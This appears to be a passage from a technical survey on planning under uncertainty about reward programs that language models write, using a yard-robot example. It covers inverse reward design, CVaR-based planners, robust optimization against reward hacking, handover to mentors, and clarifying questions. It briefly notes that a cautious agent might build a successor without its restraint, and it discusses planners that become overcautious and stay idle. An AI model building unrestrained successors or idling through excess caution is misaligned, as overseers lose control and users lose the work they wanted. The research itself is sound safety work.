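Treating sampled reward programs as independent evidence of the user's intent leads to false confidence. Suppose there are three possible objectives, R1, R2 and R3, and an engineer assumes that each program has a 0.6 chance of matching the intended one and a 0.2 chance of matching each of the other two. Starting from equal priors, a batch with eight programs like R1, one like R2 and one like R3 would give R1 a probability of 99.9% and R2 about one chance in 2,200. More samples in the same proportions would make the result more extreme, even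 though the user had provided no further information. If the samples only show how the model interprets the instruction, more of them should bring the estimate closer to the model's frequencies, such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Even those frequencies depend on how the engineer asks for the reward functions. Cardenoso and Caarls use a single prompt to request a batch of distinct ones. Such a prompt could return R1, R2 and R3 once each, and a planner that counted them would give each a weight of one third. Ten separate requests might instead give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the path-only case, the robot follows the path under the equal weights but goes through the concrete under the unequal ones, so how the engineer asks can determine whether the robot damages the slab.

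Using several language models helps somewhat. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated across models, and more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A second model also can't restore what the user left out of the instruction, though it may be better at guessing it.

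Varying the environment in the prompt may be more informative than repeating the request. An engineer could ask for one program for a yard with grass and another for a yard with wet concrete. Ratner and colleagues took this approach with people. The model's answers would still contain no new evidence from the user, but they would show how the model interprets the instruction when the yard contains wet concrete.

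When sources conflict, multiplying their likelihoods can give meaningless results. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. At least one of the inferences from her words and from her choices must rest on a wrong assumption, and every possible reward may then be very unlikely under one source or the other. The paper proposes falling back on a broader distribution. If errors affect each feature separately, that distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from either source.

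For R2 and R3, this rule combines a grass penalty of 2 or 20 with a concrete penalty of 20 or 0. The four combinations are R1, R2, R3 and a new program that penalizes both surfaces by 20. Under the new program, Plan A returns −14, Plan B −15, Plan C 2 and Plan D 0. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a reward distribution for use in a new environment needs to contain the true reward, because rewards that led to identical behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour there. But mixing weights cannot correct an error that both programs share, such as a missing penalty for concrete.

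### Existing work on generated reward code

A short search of preprints and the web found no work that applies inverse reward design to reward code written by a language model. The closest methods use different evidence or infer something else. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) treats a language model's rankings of trajectories as noisy evidence about the true reward and derives a posterior over the reward's parameters. It assumes the language model understands the task and makes only random errors, so it would not account for a preference the model consistently overlooks. GRACE, by Sapora and colleagues, infers reward code from demonstrations. *The Alignment Auditor* infers a distribution over a language model's own objectives from its behaviour.

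Researchers could measure the missing error model directly. They could give people known objectives in a simulated yard, collect the instructions they write, and have language models turn the instructions into reward programs. They could then compare each objective with its instruction to see what people leave out, and each instruction with its programs to see what the language models add, drop or misread.

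## Planning cautiously under several reward programs

A program posterior gives the probability of each reading of an instruction, but the robot still needs a rule for choosing a plan. If it chooses the plan with the highest mean return, it goes through the wet concrete in the yard example, where the weights are 0.8 for R1 and 0.1 each for R2 and R3.

### Why uncertainty alone brings no caution

A return is a sum of rewards, so averaging the returns of several programs gives the same number as averaging the programs first and computing one return:

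Σᵢ pᵢ Gᵢ(x) = G_avg(x), where G_avg is the return under R_avg = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the consequence, which is that maximizing expected reward throws away the uncertainty that inverse reward design worked to obtain. The average yard program subtracts 1 for each step, 3.8 for each grass cell and 2 for each cell of any other delicate surface, and it adds 10 on arrival. Plan A returns 10 − 4 − 2 = 4.0 under it, the same as its mean across the three programs. A robot that had only this program, and no doubts about it, would make the same choice as a robot with all three. (The equivalence assumes that the robot learns nothing more about the reward before it finishes.)

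With equal weights, the robot takes the path instead, but only because the average penalty for concrete has risen from 2 to 6.67. It would do the same if the penalty were 6.67 in every program.

If 20 is the right penalty for a spoiled slab, Plan A has twice the mean return of Plan C. Maximizing the mean is reasonable over many errands when the risks are independent, because the losses average out. For example, if a wheel slipped on one run in ten, independently each time, and each slip reduced the return by 20, 100 runs of Plan A would return about 400 in total, with a standard deviation of 60. Uncertainty about intent doesn't average out, because the user's wishes are the same on every errand. Unless the user corrects the robot, 100 runs of Plan A return 600 with probability 0.9 and −1,400 with probability 0.1, while 100 runs of Plan C return 200 for certain. The penalty of 20 is also a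 language model's guess, and the right penalty could be much larger.

### Rules that count the bad cases more heavily

The next table applies five rules to the weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Rule | A: wet concrete | B: grass | C: path | D: stays put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Worst case | −14 | −15 | 2 | 0 | C |
| CVaR over the worst 20% | −4 | −6 | 2 | 0 | C |
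| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 0 | C |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 0 | −2.4 | 2 | 0 | C |

The worst-case rule scores each plan by its lowest return under any candidate. It ignores the weights, so R2 counts as much at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.1.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the probability, called the tail. For Plan A, the worst 20% consists of the 10% on R2, which gives −14, and another 10% from the programs that give 6, so the average is −4. A smaller tail makes the criterion more cautious. CVaR gives Plan A its worst-case score when the tail is 10% or less, and its mean when the tail is 100%. Plan A scores higher than Plan C once the tail exceeds 50%.

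A related measure, value at risk, is the highest level that a plan's return reaches with at least a stated probability. At 80%, Plan A scores 6 because it returns 6 with probability 0.9, so the score does not reflect the possible damage to the concrete. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR partly for this reason. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

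Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is easy to compute, but rescaling one program can change which plan the robot chooses. Multiplying R2 by 0.1 raises Plan A's score from 1 to 4.15 and lowers Plan C's from 2 to 1.55, which puts Plan A ahead. The rule also penalizes a plan for doing unusually well under one program. Suppose a fifth plan returned 2 under R1 and R3 and 32 under R2. It would never do worse than Plan C, but its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 9, so its score would be 0.5 and the robot would reject it.

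A weighted average of the mean and CVaR lets the designer choose how much mean reward to give up for safety. If λ is the weight on the mean, Plan A scores 4λ − 4(1 − λ) = 8λ − 4, which exceeds Plan C's score of 2 only if λ is above 0.75.

### The worst case per step or per route

A route can be bad for different reasons at different points, so the designer has to decide when to take the minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two methods. One sums the rewards along the whole route under each candidate and takes the lowest total. The other takes the lowest reward at each step, possibly from a different candidate each time, and sums those minimums.

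The two versions give the same result for the four yard plans because no plan crosses more than one delicate cell. They differ for a four-step route that crosses one cell of grass and one of wet concrete. The route's lowest total under any single program is −16, under R2. When it is scored step by step, it loses 20 for the grass under R3 and 20 for the concrete under R2, and its score is −34. The step-by-step robot behaves as if it had a single program with both large penalties, although no candidate program contains both.

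The step-by-step version was much more reliable in Lavaland, the grid world with unexpected lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was a side effect of sampling. When the planner takes the minimum at each step, one sampled reward function can penalize lava and another can penalize some other terrain, whereas whole-route minimums require a single sample to penalize every dangerous terrain. Step-by-step planning is also simpler, because the minimums form an ordinary reward function, while the lowest total of a route doesn't break down into rewards for individual states. One weakness is that shaping bonuses no longer cancel, since the minimum may include one step's bonus and leave out the next.

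### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding 20 to every plan's return under R2 doesn't change the preferences R2 expresses. But Plan A then returns 6 under all three programs, while Plan C's lowest return is still 2, so a robot that maximizes its worst-case return chooses Plan A and drives through the concrete. Ranking plans by their mean return avoids this problem, because the constant raises every plan's mean equally.

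Rewards are only meaningful in comparison with something, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a reference value from each candidate's returns before taking the minimum. The choice of reference matters a great deal. This table shows each plan's worst result relative to each of five possible references.

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put (Plan D) | −14 | −15 | 2 | 0 | C |
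| The path (Plan C) | −16 | −17 | 0 | −2 | C |
| The grass route (Plan B) | −17 | 0 | −1 | −3 | B |
| The concrete route (Plan A) | 0 | −21 | −4 | −6 | A |
| The best plan under each program | −17 | −21 | −4 | −6 | C |

If the reference is one of the plans, it always scores 0, and another plan can replace it only by being better under every candidate. The reference therefore acts as a default. If the default is Plan A, the cautious robot drives through the concrete, because no other plan is better under R1.

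Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first fixes the value of the initial state at zero, and the robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. The second is the average behaviour from training, and with it the robot tends to do what the designer has already seen. In the yard, it would choose Plan C if the designer tested R1 on paved ground, or Plan B if her test yard also had grass. The third is log Σ exp(G), summed over all available routes. This is close to the return of the best plan and gives almost the same scores as the last row of the table.

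Behaviour from training worked best as the reference in their preliminary comparison. They attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so that a familiar kind of route was usually still available. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation.

### BROIL: balancing the mean against the tail

Brown and colleagues turned the mixture of mean and CVaR into a planning algorithm, BROIL. It accepts any posterior over reward functions, including one from inverse reward design, and works as follows:

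1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior and record their probabilities pᵢ.
2. Describe a policy by its occupancies, u(s, a), which are the discounted number of times it is expected to take action a in state s. Linear constraints keep these numbers consistent with the transition rule.
3. Compute the policy's return Gᵢ under each reward function. This is a weighted sum of the occupancies.
4. Maximize λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR over all permitted occupancies.
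5. Divide each u(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

Step 4 uses a formula for CVaR that also works for a finite set of candidates. With a tail of size q,

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − Gᵢ)].

For Plan A and a 20% tail, σ = 6 gives 6 − 5 × 0.1 × 20 = −4, as before, and no other σ gives a higher value. The formula makes the whole problem a linear program, which standard software can solve. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

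Their first test concerned a factory machine that wears out over four stages. Replacing parts was expensive, while doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and a 1% tail, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced any parts. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced expected return but greatly improved returns in the tail.

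A policy that sometimes replaces parts, say half the time, has a moderate expected return under every reward function, which improves its CVaR. But at each decision it still either replaces the parts or leaves them. Similarly, a robot that crossed the concrete on a coin toss would have a better CVaR than one that always crossed it, but it would leave the same tracks whenever it crossed.

In the second test, a grid had white and red cells of unknown cost, and one demonstration suggested a mild preference for white. The demonstration didn't cover the top-right corner, where the shortest way out crossed red. Brown and colleagues tried two versions of BROIL. The first evaluated a policy by its return alone. At λ = 0, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also be costly and the detour crossed more of them. The second evaluated the return relative to the demonstrator's,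 so any red cell counted as a risky departure. At λ = 0, it avoided red entirely, but it took the shortcut as λ increased.

BROIL had a higher expected return and better outcomes in the lower tail than two earlier algorithms, one that ignored risk and one that planned for the worst case. However, Brown and colleagues measured this on the same posterior that BROIL had optimized against, so the result shows that the planner works when the posterior is right but does not test whether the posterior is right.

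### A version for larger problems

Linear programming requires a known transition rule and a list of all states, which few robots have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, improves a neural network policy through trial and error:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
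2. Score the same trajectories under every candidate reward function, and average them to estimate each return Gᵢ.
3. Find the best σ in the CVaR formula by trying each Gᵢ in turn.
4. Give each candidate the weight pᵢλ, plus an extra pᵢ(1 − λ)/q if its return is no higher than σ.
5. Adjust the policy to make actions more likely if they do well under the weighted candidates, then repeat.

With λ = 0.5 and a 5% tail, a candidate reward program in the tail, where the policy currently does worst, gets 21 times the weight of an equally probable one outside it. Scoring the same trajectories under several candidates takes extra computation but no extra experience in the environment.

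In one test, the policy had to steer a point to a goal past a gray region of uncertain value. Entering the region was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. At high λ the policy went straight through, at 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a long detour. At λ = 0, the most cautious objective, training became unstable, and the resulting policy had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2.

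Javed and colleagues also tested rewards inferred from a few human preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a simulated robot had to pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray border. Three comparisons were not enough to establish whether the user valued the trash or just being in the white area. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for a method that used the same posterior but optimized the mean reward, and 3.4 for the best of the other methods. It also spent the least time in the gray border.

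The mean reward function gave about equal weight to trash and white ground, so a robot could earn reward just by staying in the white area. Some candidate reward functions penalized white ground, and collecting trash was the only behaviour that did well under those too, so in this case caution made the robot more active.

In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the best alternative scored 1.7. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. A user who has to choose λ before seeing the results might do less well.

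### Satisfying a belief about rules

Some instructions are easier to write as rules about sequences than as numerical rewards. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, for example "never touch the grass" or "put down the plate before the bowl". A formula in this language is either satisfied or not, so there is no problem of scale, but the planner still has to decide what it means to satisfy several uncertain formulas. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give four criteria:

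- Most likely: satisfy the formula with the highest probability.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, regardless of probability.
- Minimum regret: maximize the probability-weighted sum of scores, where a satisfied formula scores 1 and a violated one scores −1.
- Chance constrained: keep the most likely formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drop the rest, and maximize the weighted sum over those that remain.

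Suppose the yard robot has three candidate rules: "deliver the crate" with probability 0.8, "deliver it without touching concrete" with probability 0.1, and "deliver it without touching grass" with probability 0.1. The most likely rule permits Plans A, B and C, and so does the chance constraint with δ = 0.2. Maximum coverage and minimum regret both select Plan C, which satisfies all three rules.

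Despite its name, the minimum-regret criterion is a simple average. It still selects a route that avoids the concrete because none of the rules takes time into account, so the four extra steps don't lower the reward. Averaging becomes dangerous when a likely benefit, such as speed, can outweigh an unlikely harm.

The criteria differ more when the formulas conflict. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, two compatible formulas have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, incompatible with both, has a probability of 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two and violates the third, even though the third is probably right, whereas minimum regret satisfies only the third.

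A robot arm then set a dinner table with eight objects, three of which it had to stack in a fixed order. The posterior inferred from 30 demonstrations contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. These are the results of 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion.

| Criterion | Formulas kept | Violations | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
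| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, and relying on it alone caused a violation in about half the runs. Keeping two more formulas removed nearly all the violations, even though the true formula was not among the three. Presumably one of the two added formulas contained the missing constraint. A planner can therefore be safe without the correct hypothesis if its candidates together include the necessary constraints. Planning more cautiously also reduced variety, and the most cautious policy used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders.

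### Guarding against every correlated reward

A finite candidate set can leave out the true objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid listing candidates. They assume that the designer has a proxy reward and a reference policy that behaves acceptably, and that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The planner then maximizes its return under the worst reward function that has that correlation with the proxy.

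There are infinitely many such functions, but the worst case has a formula. After rescaling the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, each policy scores

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where P is the average proxy reward the policy collects and χ² measures how far its pattern of visits departs from the reference policy's. If the true reward has the assumed correlation, and the new policy goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, this score is a guaranteed minimum for the improvement in true reward.

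The reference policy scores 0. At r = 0.9, a policy with P = 1 and χ² = 2 scores 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46, so it is certain to be an improvement. At r = 0.4, the same policy scores 0.4 − 0.92 = −0.52, so the planner keeps the reference policy. In general, the planner stays closer to the reference policy when the proxy is less trustworthy.

The correlation sets no limit on how bad the true reward could be in places the reference policy never visits. If the yard robot's reference policy always used the path, the planner would stay off the concrete even if no one had written R2, but it would also stay off the grass and anything else new. To reduce this excess caution, Liu and colleagues developed a second version that considers only rewards made from a known list of features, with weights of zero or more.

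They tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, and in training a language model. The proxy in the pandemic task left out political costs, which had a large weight in the true reward. The main version had the best worst-case return for traffic, the pandemic, glucose control and the language model. It beat ORPO, an earlier method that also penalizes departures from a reference policy, and its true reward remained competitive. The version with known features did best against worst-case rewards built from those features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from its list, which is the problem of the missing hypothesis again.

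The correlation r is also hard to choose. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They note that there is no principled way to choose r.

### Handing over control in unfamiliar situations

The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, is cautious about untried schemes even when no candidate program identifies the danger. This theoretical agent considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain from an untried scheme and much to lose.

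At each step, the agent computes the highest value it can expect from continuing on its own. If that value is −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so it hands over control whenever p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event that a short program can describe. If the shortest such program has K bits, the guarantee requires L to be at least 2^(K + C), where C is an unknown constant.

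Guarding against more complicated events therefore raises the bound on how often the agent loses confidence and hands over control. The bound grows in proportion to L, and each extra bit in an event's description doubles the required L, so ten extra bits raise the bound about a thousandfold.

No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result that requires performing better than any mentor can. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor who takes over later could be unable to stop. The idea is appealing for a yard robot because a first encounter with wet concrete would trigger a handover even if all ten generated programs ignored concrete.

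### Covering several readings with varied behaviour

Another response to uncertainty is to offer several answers, so that at least one suits whatever the user meant. ROSA, a method introduced in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026), draws n answers from the policy, finds the highest score among them under each candidate reward function, and averages those scores.

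If each candidate has a different single correct answer and all candidates are equally likely, the best policy gives each answer equally often. With unequal weights, it gives the more probable answers more often. For weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and two attempts (n = 2), GX-Chen and colleagues' formula gives frequencies of 88%, 6% and 6%. For n = 10, it gives 43%, 28% and 28%, because the policy has less need to repeat the most probable answer when it has more attempts.

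For pairs of yard plans, Plans A and B together score 5.7, since A is best under R1 and R3 and B is best under R2. Plans A and C score 5.6, and two copies of Plan C score 2. The top pair therefore consists of the two plans that could do serious damage. This is harmless if the user looks at both plans and picks one, but the method is unsuitable for the robot because it drives only one route and can't undo a mistake on the concrete.

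Language models often produce several drafts, and GX-Chen and colleagues focused on that case. They trained a model on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which rewarded a different length of answer. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four length ranges without losing accuracy.

ROSA was also compared with cautious rules. Eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the correct solution, and the learner had no information about which. ROSA was more robust than training on the average score, the minimum score, or the average minus the standard deviation.

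The cautious rules would struggle here when faulty judges reject the correct solution. Its minimum score is then 0, the same as a wrong one's. If three of the eight judges accept it, its mean score is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.484, so subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −0.11. An answer that all eight judges reject gets 0, so the rule that subtracts the standard deviation ranks it above the correct solution.

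### Choosing among reward programs by social choice

The cautious planners above keep several reward functions until they choose a policy. The Social Choice Language Model, a 2025 system, instead has a language model write many reward programs and then picks one using rules from voting theory. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues developed it in *Balancing Act* for a maternal health programme in India, where health workers can call only some of the enrolled mothers. An instruction might prioritise both low-income and older mothers, but a single reward program can easily favour one group at the expense of the other.

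The system generates 20 Python programs. It simulates the calls that each program would lead to and scores how well they serve each part of the instruction. The user chooses the rule that combines each program's scores. The utilitarian rule maximizes their sum, the egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest score, and the Nash rule maximizes their product, which usually gives a result between the other two. If every score is within a factor of 0.9 of the truth in either direction, the chosen program loses at most 19% (1 − 0.9²) of the best achievable welfare.

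In simulations based partly on real records, with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, this selection produced a combined gain of 13.1% for the requested groups, compared with 6.8% when the language model chose the program itself.

Users can also ask the system not to change how benefits are distributed across features that the instruction doesn't mention, such as education. With these extra requests and the utilitarian rule, the measure of unintended shifts fell from 0.316 to 0.099, and the requested groups gained 15.4%. Adding the same requests to the language model's prompt, without the separate selection step, reduced shifts only slightly and eliminated the gain. Such a protection would suit the yard because it covers surfaces that the user didn't think to name.

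The utilitarian and egalitarian rules have the same form as the equal-weight mean and the worst case, respectively, but they are used for a different problem. A user who asks for priority for two groups wants both, so a compromise between them is correct. R1, R2 and R3 are rival guesses about what one user wants, and at most one is right. A compromise between them is useful only because it protects against choosing the wrong one, and its value depends on their probabilities, which an unweighted vote ignores.

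### When caution goes too far

The main objection to pessimistic planning is that it treats all unfamiliar things as threats, a pot of gold as well as lava. In a milder case from Javed and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm could pass through a region with an 80% chance of a bonus of 2 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 2. Entering the region was worth 1.4 on average, but the arm entered it less often as λ fell.

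Pessimism can also lead to inaction. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. The yard robot faces the same problem if a fallen branch blocks the path and rules out Plan C. The worst cases are then −14 for Plan A, −15 for Plan B and 0 for Plan D, so the robot chooses Plan D and stays put.

Generated code makes this more likely, because a larger batch has more chances to include a faulty program. Suppose 1% of the weight goes to a copy of R1 with a sign error that subtracts 10 on arrival. Every delivery then has a negative worst case, so a robot that maximizes the strict minimum stops working even when the path is clear. CVaR over the worst 20% only lowers Plan C's score from 2 to 1, which is still better than staying put. This is a good reason to prefer CVaR to a strict minimum when a language model writes the candidates.

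A robot sometimes seems overcautious because its reward programs have no penalty for inaction. Plan D scores 0 under every program because nobody included a penalty for failing to deliver. If the crate held medicine and leaving it in the yard carried a penalty of 20, a robot that plans for the worst case would take Plan A when its path was blocked. In that case, the remedy is to estimate the harm of waiting more accurately and leave the robot's level of caution unchanged.

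The right amount of caution also depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the vacuum cleaner can carry on, so a single λ would not suit both.

But the robot can't distinguish gold from lava at any setting of λ if the candidate programs give both the same range of values. It needs more evidence, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be crucial for getting it.

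## Asking the user when candidate programs disagree

The yard robot could find out whether it may drive across the wet concrete by asking the user one question. But asking takes the user's time and delays the delivery, so the robot needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the expected return of the best plan after hearing the answer, minus the expected return of the best plan now:

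V = Σₐ P(a) maxₓ E[G(x) | a] − maxₓ E[G(x)],

where a runs over the possible answers and x over the plans. The robot should ask if V is greater than the cost of asking, measured in the same units as the reward. If the answers are truthful, V is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer and keep its original plan.

Suppose the robot asks, "Is the wet surface off limits?" A yes points to R2, and a no leaves R1 and R3.

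| | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan without asking | C, mean return 2 | A, mean return 4.0 |
| After a yes | B, return 3 (probability 1/3) | B, return 3 (probability 0.1) |
| After a no | A, return 6 (probability 2/3) | A, return 6 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected return after the answer | 5 | 5.7 |
| Value of the question | 3 | 1.7 |

If asking a question lowers the return by 2, the robot with equal weights asks, but the robot with unequal weights drives through the concrete. If the equal weights are right, Plan A has a mean return of −0.67, and asking would have been worth 5.67 to the robot that didn't ask. Wrong weights can therefore keep a robot from asking the question that would correct them.

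As long as the robot prefers Plan A, the value of this question is 17 times the probability of R2. If asking reduces the reward by 2, the robot asks only if that probability is above about 0.12. If no candidate program penalizes concrete, the question has zero value, so the robot has no reason to ask even if asking doesn't reduce the reward.

A cautious planner can have more reason to ask than one that maximizes the mean. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a robot that uses CVaR over the worst 20% would take the path if it couldn't ask, for a return of 2. If it asks first, it gets 6 under R1 and R3 and 3 under R2, which raises its CVaR to 4.5, and this gain of 2.5 is enough to cover the penalty for asking. A robot that considers only the worst case would gain 1 by asking, from 2 to 3, which isn't enough, so it would take the path without asking.

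### Information that does not change the plan

Many systems choose the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy, or information gain. When the three programs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the question about concrete reduces the entropy by 0.47 bits on average. The question "Is the grass strictly off limits?" does the same, because it also separates a program with a weight of 0.1 from the other two. But the robot would choose Plan A after either answer about grass, so asking that question would not help with this errand.

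*Act or Clarify?* (2026) links people's clarification questions to expected regret, which is the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. For the yard robot, expected regret is 3 with equal weights and 1.7 with unequal ones. These figures equal the value of the question about concrete, so once it is answered, no further question could improve the plan. If the answer is no, the robot with equal weights still has one bit of uncertainty about whether R1 or R3 is right, but both programs rank Plan A first.

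That uncertainty could matter in a later task, in a yard with grass and no concrete, so information gain is a reasonable substitute when nobody knows which tasks will come next. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a version of it to reward clarifying questions. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the user's true goal after the user answers, so the two yard questions would earn the same reward on average.

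*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that estimates how asking a question would affect the task itself. A language model proposes possible intents in ordinary language and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer under these intents, revises the weights and scores the best response it could give. It asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the score for acting immediately.

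In a simulated kitchen, users had preferences they did not state, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of unfamiliar users, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. On ambiguous factual queries, two methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

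REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer afterwards, since a correction supplies much the same information as a reply to a question. Later correction would not help with the concrete, because it would come after the damage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used only simulated users, and their method looks only one question ahead.

### Choosing between reward functions

Questions can also be about the reward functions themselves. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, split reward design into a series of multiple-choice questions:

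1. The system picks a small set of reward functions.
2. The designer chooses the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.
3. The system updates its posterior as in inverse reward design, but the normalizing constant sums only over the functions on offer.
4. The system uses the new posterior to pick the next set.

The system picks each set for its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the designer's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the true reward were known. Subtracting this remaining uncertainty steers the system away from questions the designer would answer more or less at random.

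A user's choice can be informative even when none of the options is a good reward function. In one example, Alice is designing a flight-booking agent. She has penalized stopovers but forgotten overnight flights, because her agent never chose one by mistake. The system offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the $8 flight is evidence that she dislikes flying overnight.

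In the yard, the system could ask the designer to choose between R1, which leads to Plan A, and R2, which leads to Plan B, in a simulation with all three surfaces. With β = 1, choosing R1 would change the weights from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.88, 0.00 and 0.12, while choosing R2 would change them to 0.28, 0.72 and 0.00.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and grid navigation, with a million possible true rewards in most experiments. The questions the method chose led to better plans in new environments than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design. Even small random questions overtook ordinary inverse reward design after about five answers, because they compared suboptimal behaviours.

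When the true reward was nonlinear but the learner assumed a linear one, the posterior became confident but the plans were still poor, because the questions had narrowed down a set of rewards that did not contain the true one. The experiments also used simulated answers, generated with the same error model that the inference assumed. Because the method uses one training environment, it cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent there, such as concrete in a path-only yard.

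#### Asking in several environments

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method to batches of environments that the robot encounters during deployment. The designer sees the same set of reward functions for the whole batch but picks the best one for each environment. The posterior from one environment becomes the prior for the next. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously, using either the worst of several sampled rewards or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

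With a single environment, the learner performed close to optimally after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. With batches of environments, it fully identified the reward after 10 to 30 answers. The fastest version needed one question, answered in ten environments. When each new batch introduced features that earlier ones lacked, the robot needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance.

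The method reduces the number of questions more than it reduces human effort, because every environment needs its own answer. When Liampas used one answer for a whole batch, the posterior did not settle on a reward function. The cautious planner also had a fault he calls "blindness to success", in which the robot stayed near its starting point because everything else was uncertain. In his experiments, a program that knew the true reward gave the answers. He points out that a person does not know it and would struggle to judge a reward function by its weights alone.

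*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that chooses the environment instead of the options. It proposes a situation that should reveal a lot about the true reward, and the designer revises her reward function to work there. In a study, 14 robotics experts tried to make a simulated car merge into the left lane. Situations chosen for information gain led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than random situations or ones crowded with cars and obstacles.

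Some of the useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash. Seeing such a case also lets the designer add a feature she had left out, which is how a term for concrete might enter the yard programs. But the proposed situations come from a supplied collection, which would have to include a yard with wet concrete. All three methods use lists of feature weights instead of generated code.

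### Accepting or rejecting a performance

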